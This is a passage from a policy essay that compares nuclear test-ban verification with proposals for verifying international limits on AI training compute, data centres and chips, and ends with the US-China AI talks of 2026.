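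The Soviet advantage came from preparation. Inspectors investigating suspicious tremors would not have prevented this, because there may have been no secret explosions to find. A panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the research for the new series during the pause, and that the tests had brought sizeable gains, including lighter weapons for a given yield. The American laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like a plan to resume testing. The United States held a small underground test on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April.

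As a remedy, the United States proposed in 1962 that heads of government regularly declare that their countries were not preparing to test, and that each side be allowed to inspect the other's declared test sites a set number of times a year. This was also a form of verification, meant to detect preparations rather than explosions. The Soviet Union rejected it with the rest of the American proposal.

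The moratorium shows that the two governments could stop testing for a time without inspectors, but it is weaker evidence that they could have kept a treaty without inspectors. Either side could resume testing whenever it liked, so neither risked much by trusting the other, and Eisenhower did not need a Senate vote. Each side also had instruments that would probably have detected a large atmospheric test. Still, the pause ended because of military and political pressure, which more seismographs would not have relieved.

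### What counts as adequate verification

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the test ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton in *The Politics of Verification* (1999). She found that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. In Daley's summary of her work, whether verification counts as adequate depends on both the quality of monitoring and how much of the remaining risk political leaders decide they can accept.

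A simple calculation shows which part of the decision is political. Let *p* be the chance of catching a secret test, *G* what the cheat gains from a test that nobody catches, and *L* what it loses if caught. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the chance of detection, *p*, is 30 per cent, the loss from being caught must be more than 2.3 times the gain from cheating undetected to deter a violation. If *p* is 90 per cent, a loss of about a ninth of the gain is enough. Seismologists can estimate *p* for a test of a given size, but not how much a two-kiloton test would help Soviet weapon designers or how much Moscow would mind losing the treaty. Two officials who accept the same value of *p* can therefore disagree about whether a ban is adequately verified.

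American politicians and officials disagreed about how reliable verification had to be. Herter would have accepted an imperfect system, while conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one. Richards and Zavales attribute part of the trouble to the government's habit of asking scientists to settle the question. Bethe's 1958 panel included no diplomats or political scientists, but it judged that the political advantages of a ban outweighed the risks.

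Later administrations tried to write the standard down. The New Atlantis (2010) quotes a definition of "effective verification" from the missile negotiations of the 1980s: if the other side went beyond the limits in a "militarily significant way", the United States would detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also reveal patterns of smaller violations. The original standard is named after Paul Nitze. A comprehensive ban would have failed that standard if his 1962 panel was right about how much the Soviet Union could learn from undetectable tests, but it might have passed if Bethe was right that such tests mattered little.

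Politics cannot settle every question about verification, however. In 1959 no official could honestly have said that the Geneva network would identify most one-kiloton tests, and no one can claim today that the global network would detect every explosion of a few tonnes. Daley accepts this limit, noting that scientists can measure instruments' detection thresholds and false-alarm rates. A government may reasonably decide to tolerate the risk of undetected tests below a certain size, but not claim that there will be none. Gallagher's argument is therefore most useful where the evidence supports several reasonable answers. The dispute over three or seven inspections was probably such a case, because the benefit of each extra inspection depended heavily on the rules governing it.

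Even perfect monitoring would leave governments to decide what to do about a violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) makes this point about abolishing nuclear weapons, for which it considers verification less vital than enforcement and political relations between states. The point applies less to a test ban, since a country that detects a secret test can respond by resuming its own tests.

### Better monitoring without a comprehensive ban

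By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor undisguised underground tests about as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. Yet the powers did not conclude a comprehensive ban, even when they discussed one again in the late 1970s. This suggests that verification was not the deciding obstacle, though it may still have mattered because muffled tests remained a worry.

The 1980s are a harder test of whether verification was the deciding obstacle, because the Soviet Union largely gave up its resistance to foreign monitors. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, it unilaterally stopped testing in August 1985. The next year it let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, run seismographs near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration refused to join the pause, saying that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on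 nuclear weapons for its defence. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In 1988 each government let the other's experts measure an explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 the two countries agreed on detailed verification for their 150-kiloton limit.

*Limiting the testing of nuclear weapons* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, blames the delay mainly on several American administrations that were unwilling to accept further limits. It accuses opponents of a ban of exaggerating the uncertainties of seismic monitoring and then presenting them as a fatal flaw. This reading is partisan, but it fits the events of 1985 to 1987, when the United States declined a pause that it could have monitored better than any earlier one.

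Multilateral negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and both Moscow and Washington had stopped testing. Negotiators could draw on the work of an international group of scientific experts that had spent two decades designing and trying out a monitoring system. The conference required consensus and had failed to reach it by August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). Two weeks later President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

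The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" anywhere. It also settles the main disputes of 1958 to 1963. An international network gathers the data, and any member may request an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members approve. No country can veto an inspection, and there is no yearly quota. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, more than William Foster asked for in 1963.

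The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear research or power reactors when governments negotiated it. CTBTO (2025) lists nine that have not ratified:

| Signed but not ratified | Not signed |
|---|---|
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small or muffled tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. India objected that the treaty did not commit the existing nuclear powers to disarm. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. Better monitoring would address the American concern about hidden tests but not the other objections.

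The delay in bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) into force is strong evidence that an agreed verification system is not enough to secure a test ban, but such a system may still have been necessary. Governments negotiated the ban only after scientists had developed a monitoring system, and some might have refused to sign without one. The Cold War ended in the same years, so the effect of better monitoring is hard to separate from the effect of better relations. The ratification rule also makes the failure look more general than it is. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026 (CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*). Under a rule requiring, say, 60 ratifications, the treaty would have come into force long ago, though without binding the United States, Russia or China.

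In the meantime the largest nuclear powers have relied on voluntary moratoriums, as they did in 1958, but with far better monitoring. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that Moscow blamed Washington for keeping the treaty out of force, and that the Trump administration's approach had also put the moratorium in doubt. The monitoring system was short of money in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

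## Which AI activities an outside observer could detect

Like the negotiators of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, people who draft agreements to limit AI must choose between banning only what outsiders can detect and banning more with the help of inspectors. Satellite cameras can detect some steps in building an AI system, but others leave almost no trace.

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by using computers to adjust the weights as they process huge amounts of text and other data. Running the finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called inference. Both training and inference require specialised chips, which researchers often count in units of the H100, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs have probably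 passed 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Activity | What an outsider might see | What verification would need |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | A few very large factories | Production records and inspectors |
| Building and powering a large data centre | Construction, cooling equipment, power lines | Satellites, backed by electricity records |
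| A large training run | The data centre, but not what it is computing | Meters, devices on the chips or inspectors |
| A small run, or one spread over many sites | Little or nothing at each site | Records of where chips went, inspectors, informers |
| Running models at scale | The data centre, but not what it is computing | Meters, devices on the chips or inspectors |
| Research on algorithms | Publications and hiring, if the researchers are careless | Interviews, audits, informers |
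| Copying or stealing a finished model | Nothing | Security that stops the copy from leaving |

### Chip factories

Chip-making is to AI much what uranium mining was to atomic energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, because everything else depends on it. It is also far more concentrated than mining. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few companies could count new chips and follow them to their destinations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips this way instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

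A register that began today would miss the chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. McCloy raised the same problem of an unknown starting stock with Khrushchev in 1961. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also lists national inventories of items with both civilian and military uses among the problems that nuclear arms control and AI treaties share.

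### How much power a training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, using H100s that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This rate is about 40 per cent of the chip's top speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

100 days = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds

10²⁷ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) = 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations a second

(1.16 × 10²⁰) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = about 290,000 chips

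The run needs about 400 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure per chip, about 1.5 kilowatts, or 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

By 2026 most new spending had moved to Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. In the table, each chip is assumed to perform 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and need 2 kilowatts.

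| Size of a 100-day run | H100s | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 400 MW | 129,000 | 260 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,290 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 MW | 129 | 0.26 MW |

Even the largest of these runs would no longer need all the capacity of the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The 10²⁷ run would occupy about a fifth of it for 100 days, or all of it for 19 days.

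Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt site can use air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study, in which a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones.

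Outsiders would therefore probably detect the site of the 10²⁷ run but miss the site of the 10²⁵ run. A government could try to do the larger run slowly at a small site, but 10 megawatts would power only about 7,100 H100s, which would take eleven years to finish the larger run and about 40 days to finish the smaller one. With Blackwell chips, the larger run would take seven years and the smaller one 26 days.

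Splitting the large run among many sites is a more serious possibility. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places work on one model. The 290,000 H100s would fill 58 such sites, each using 7 megawatts. But every extra site adds to the risk of exposure. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 69 per cent.

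A government could also disguise a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100s, which could complete the 10²⁷ run in about 290 days. Electricity records might reveal it, but only if the power company cooperated. Other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also use power just as steadily. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some using up to 500 megawatts.

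### Telling training from inference

An analyst can find a 400-megawatt data centre on a satellite image without knowing whether it is training a new model or running old ones. Seismologists had the same trouble with underground nuclear tests. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that, without another state's consent, a state can observe the general outline of the other's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but not the details of its computations.

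Training differs physically from inference because, after the model makes a prediction, the computer also works backwards through the calculation to find how to change each weight. With this extra step, training uses three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). An observer could not identify training from total energy use alone, since inference on three times as much text would use just as much energy.

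The power used by a large training run also rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a method to detect this cycle from a data centre's power meter. They tested it only on simulated data, where it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Most of the disguises they tried failed, and the one that worked made training much less efficient. Other machinery with a similar cycle can cause false alarms.

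The meter would have to be installed on the other country's territory, beyond the operator's control. It is more like the sealed "black box" seismographs of 1962 than a satellite, and governments would have to agree to it.

Applying the 1963 approach strictly would therefore mean limiting data centres themselves, for example by banning any above 100 megawatts. As with the Antarctic ban on nuclear explosions, governments would not have to judge what the activity was for. They would also have some warning of a violation, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. But companies already use large data centres to run models for their customers, whereas neither superpower had been carrying out nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

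### Compute thresholds and the magnitude threshold of 1960

Most detailed proposals limit training compute instead. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A 100-day run on H100s would need a 0.4-megawatt site at the lowest ceiling, which satellites would miss, and a 400-megawatt site at the highest, which they could hardly overlook.

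Governments worry about what an AI model can do, and training compute is a proxy for this that can at least be measured by counting operations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. They know of no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

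The American proposal of February 1960 similarly used seismic magnitude as a proxy for yield, but it relied on a mistaken estimate of how rock affects the relation between the two. Seismologists could correct the error once they had good data, because the rock at a test site stays much the same. The relation between training compute and capability, however, keeps changing as developers find better algorithms and training data, so a fixed compute ceiling permits more capable models each year.

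If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls from *C*₀ to *C* in

*t* = log(*C*₀ ÷ *C*) ÷ log *r* years

The table shows how long it would take for a capability that now needs 10²⁷ operations to need only 10²⁵. That reduction would move the work from a site that satellites can find to one they would probably miss.

| Yearly reduction | Basis | Time to fall a hundredfold |
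|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's estimate | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had enough information on only three families of models to work out how capability rises with compute, and its results range from no yearly reduction to a 50-fold one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but acknowledges that this is a rough guess.

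The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers have proposed an international halt to advanced AI development. The paper estimates how quickly later developers match a capability that somebody has already reached. This is the relevant rate for a secret project trying to catch up with a frontier that has stopped advancing, but the result depends on the author's subjective weighting of different capability levels.

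These figures are easy to confuse with the falling price of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper chips can lower that price without changing the number of operations needed for training. A developer may also spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

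A treaty might itself slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains up to 2023 came from two innovations that save more compute in larger runs. In one comparison, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If large runs stopped, some of these gains might stop too. But Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better training data, which developers could keep improving under a ceiling.

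A growing stock of chips also leaves countries less time to respond if another country secretly breaks a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development during which available compute keeps increasing, so a violator reaches the frozen frontier sooner.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that a ceiling alone would not be enough, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models beneath it. The best-developed proposal for a halt, a draft treaty from MIRI, allows for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let governments change its thresholds and would restrict research that makes AI more capable.

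### Research and copied models

A limit on compute would stay effective only as long as governments could control research, which is one of the hardest activities to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s would draw only about 11 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

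Outside observers could still detect some signs of research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute much to frontier research. Most of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue rely on people and records. They include whistleblower rewards, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and code reviews. These mechanisms would work less well if AI systems took over the research, because software is easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists.

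Once a dangerous model exists, monitoring large data centres is no longer enough. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that had deleted such a model might be unable to prove that no copies remained. Hidden bombs posed a similar problem, although they could not be copied like files.

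Barnett therefore prefers to stop dangerous models from being trained. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. They also propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the far larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Someone who stole the weights could still run a few copies unnoticed elsewhere, though serving millions of users would take a large data centre.

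### What the proposals could verify now

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to establish where chips are. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, servers in known places could exchange signals with each chip and use the response time to calculate its maximum distance from them, but someone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could fake the answers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of the approaches they examine need years of research and development, though physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

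Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use.

The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Governments could start these with fairly little preparation, but how well they worked would depend on how well the people involved kept secrets. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

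Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computations are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special verification hardware and building a data centre, trusted by both sides, where each side's records could be checked without revealing secrets. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and expect verification there to remain limited even then. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as on-chip meters that count operations.

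Scher, Abecassis and colleagues nevertheless believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two judgements are compatible because Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on protecting their secrets, while the draft treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, those chips would have to be switched off. Anyone could verify that they had no power, but their owner could not use them.

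The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also forbids groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the rate in the earlier example, 16 H100s would pass the lower threshold in 18 days but need about five years to reach the upper one. An owner could therefore break the monitoring rule without exceeding the chip limit, but could not break the ban in any reasonable time.

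Finding larger undeclared groups of chips is the hardest part. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a known group of chips, but does not cover undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals they compare also concentrate on monitoring known sites. They estimate that remote detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. For groups between that size and the draft treaty's limit of 16, governments would have to depend on sales records, informers and inspectors.

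## Whether verification would decide the fate of an AI agreement

Because outsiders could not find every group of AI chips, it is tempting to see verification as the main obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. That view depends on four claims:

1. Each country would accept limits if the other did.
2. Each fears that the other would cheat and get away with it.
3. Catching a cheat would require access that exposes military and commercial secrets.
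4. No agreement that requires less access is worth having.

If all four are true, better verification could make an agreement possible. But if either country would refuse limits anyway, even perfect instruments would not produce one. Governments also need not wait for better instruments if a less demanding agreement is worth having.

### Whether the leading country would accept limits

A government that expects to win a race has little reason to call it off, however well it can monitor its rival. Daley accepts this, writing that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". If a large enough lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage, the leading country would have no reason to take part in monitoring, even if the country behind welcomed it.

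Suppose a country values winning a lasting lead at 100, losing the race at −100, and a perfectly verified agreement at 10. If it puts its chance of winning at *q*, it prefers the agreement when

100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) < 10

So *q* must be below 0.55. If both governments think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, neither will sign, although they cannot both be right.

Now suppose the race also carries a chance *d* of a disaster that would cost each country 1,000, whoever was ahead. The condition becomes

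(1 − *d*)(200*q* − 100) − 1,000*d* < 10

If *d* is 1 per cent, the country signs if it puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent or less. If *d* is 10 per cent, it signs even if it is certain of winning. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a change in beliefs about the danger could make an agreement attractive even if monitoring does not improve. Finke similarly expects that governments more worried about large-scale risks from AI would care less about sovereignty and about how easily they could verify the conditions for relaxing a limit.

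Even governments that both wanted limits could disagree about who should act first. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, criticised the Baruch Plan on these grounds in 1946. Wallace thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would give up both immediately, and the United States would then decide whether to continue.

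An AI agreement that began with a full count of chips could put the weaker country in the same position if the leader kept training new models during the count. If the leader had to stop first, it would give up its advantage before knowing how many chips its rival had. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a one-year pause while inspectors counted chips could matter a great deal.

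History gives some support to the view that interests matter more than verification. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Limited Test Ban Treaty fits this pattern, because the three powers that gave up atmospheric tests could continue testing underground.

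The 1958 moratorium is a partial exception. The nuclear powers had no good substitute for a full nuclear explosion, but they already had large arsenals and could resume testing at will. The finding also rests on few cases, and almost any limit that governments accept leaves them some alternative that a historian could later call a substitute. A ceiling on training compute would leave developers free to improve their algorithms and data, which would make the ceiling easier to accept but less effective.

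Interests can also change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

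### Whether fear of cheating would prevent an agreement

Governments have sometimes signed agreements that they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but set up no inspection body. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, so a hidden stock of anthrax would not have decided a war between them. The Soviet Union went on to run a large secret germ weapons programme. The convention shows that fear of cheating need not prevent an agreement, but it gives little reason to expect that governments will comply after signing.

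Whether governments could tolerate the same risk with AI depends on how much a secret project could gain before anyone responded. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a government that seized the Authority's plants would have needed a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. A large training run might take 100 days. If monitors noticed it after 30 days and the two governments argued about the evidence for another 60, only ten days would remain to stop it. Daley points out that evidence no longer serves as a warning if it arrives after a developer has trained and copied the model.

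The fear of cheating is a stronger obstacle to an agreement if one secret model could bring a lasting advantage. If cheating gained a country only a few months' progress, the other could resume its own training and catch up, much as either side could have resumed nuclear tests after 1963.

Detecting a violation would not ensure a response either. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how governments reacted when inspectors reported violations of nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country and report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. In 2021 the international chemical weapons inspectorate suspended some of Syria's membership rights for breaking the ban, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so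 neither could expect the Council to punish the other for breaking an AI agreement.

A change of government can also end an agreement that inspectors are monitoring. Iran accepted extensive inspections under a nuclear deal that took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew two years later under President Trump. His administration complained that verification was weak, which supporters of the deal disputed. But it also thought the deal gave Iran too much, so the inspectors' findings could not settle the argument.

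Most proposals for an AI agreement treat its limits as temporary, so governments would also have to agree on when to relax them, a question that test bans did not raise. Finke surveyed the exit terms of several arms control and environmental treaties and found that none of them set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse.

Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Any country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice period would give the other members a chance to respond, but they would still have to trust the new organisation to judge when AI had become safe enough.

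### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

A nuclear test site had one purpose and an Antarctic station had few secrets, but a large data centre may use the same chips for permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

To check that a training run stayed below a limit, monitors might ask how many chips the site had, how its operator had connected them, and how heavily they were used. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did national security work. A company would risk exposing how it trains its models, which may be its most valuable secret.

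Daley draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos stay in one place and have one purpose, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. A data centre is as easy to spot as a row of silos, but like a fermenter, it has many uses.

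Governments could try to keep military work in separate data centres and open only the civilian ones to inspection. This would protect many secrets but also give a government an obvious place to train a forbidden model. Hatz cites Hickey, who studied the 1987 missile treaty and recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. That would be simpler for equipment built into a weapon than for a general-purpose chip, which can switch between jobs without anyone touching it.

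The best objection to the claim about secrets is that inspectors may not need to see them. A sealed device could report only that a run had stayed below the limit. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, also in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that researchers could make AI verification about as manageable as verification was in nuclear arms control if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

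### How better monitoring can increase the fear of spying

Daley doubts that better technology alone would solve the problem, because the same analysis that detects a violation can extract secrets from apparently harmless data. A single report that a data centre has kept to the rules may reveal little, but a year of such reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable its equipment is. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures and hiring records, and could store the data to analyse years later with better AI.

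In Daley's account, this fear leads the inspected country to share less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is keeping the agreement. Opponents in the other country cite this doubt and demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the inspected country even more worried about spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The test ban talks support only part of this argument. Soviet leaders resisted inspectors because they feared spying, and American critics used the possibility of hidden tests to demand more certainty. But as seismology improved, the United States reduced its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven. Better monitoring reduced the need for access in that case, probably because a distant seismograph revealed little except tremors. Records from inside a data centre could reveal much more.

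Daley also does not estimate how strongly each side would react to the other. If each new demand for access were smaller than the last, the two governments might still settle on terms.

The main remedy Daley proposes, among several, is "filterability", or designing the monitoring system so that it can separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Technical experts would test what an adversary could learn from repeated reports, and from combining them with other data. The inspected country could check what the monitors had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement against a determined state.

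Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on which threats to test, to limit arguments about possible evasion. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and a panel trusted by all parties would publish its conclusions and margins of error while keeping the evasion methods secret. Such a panel might have helped in 1960, when scientists disagreed about how well decoupling would work. But it could not have told Eisenhower how much risk to accept, and a government that distrusted the panel could reject its findings.

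Daley also recommends that companies and government agencies begin testing monitoring systems before their countries take fixed positions on a treaty, working in short cycles because AI changes quickly. The treaty would need a fast procedure for investigating suspicions and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the violation, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

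### Narrower agreements and the talks of 2026

The easiest claim to dispute is that only a highly intrusive agreement is worth having. Daley's own example would let both countries continue developing AI, but would require them to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and accept monitoring of it. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, which would be useful if neither was sure of winning. But the agreement would not prevent either country from building a dangerous model, and someone would still have to look for undeclared runs.

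Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest another possibility, which combines limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules for how the countries that have it may use it. They consider this the only international option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did much the same for nuclear weapons. It would restrict the United States and China less than limits on their own development would, but for the same reason it would do little to prevent either from losing control of its own system.

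By late 2026 the United States and China had begun with something even more modest. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Less than a week later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to create a channel for such alerts (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

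On 10 November Bessent described a broader dialogue that the two countries were setting up, in which he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Like Open Skies, it would provide information without imposing limits, but neither country would send observers into the other's territory. Either government could still hide an embarrassing incident from the other.

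Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, planned for Shenzhen later in November, would advance the dialogue.

Trump's September remark fits the view that interests come first, since he gave the American lead as his reason rather than the difficulty of catching Chinese violations. But until the two governments discuss a specific limit, nobody can know how much they would disagree about verifying it.

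### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The table gives some of the main differences between AI and early nuclear weapons, drawing on Zaidi and Dafoe and on Hatz.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons, 1945–63 | AI | Consequence for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Governments must control companies as well as themselves |
| Economic value | Uncertain at first | Already large | Limits cost more |
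| Visible events | Test explosions | No equivalent explosion | Outside observers have less evidence |
| Value of further progress | Levels off once a country can always retaliate | No obvious point at which it levels off | Countries have less reason to stop |
| Evidence of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Experts disagree about the largest risks | Governments may not agree on what to prevent |

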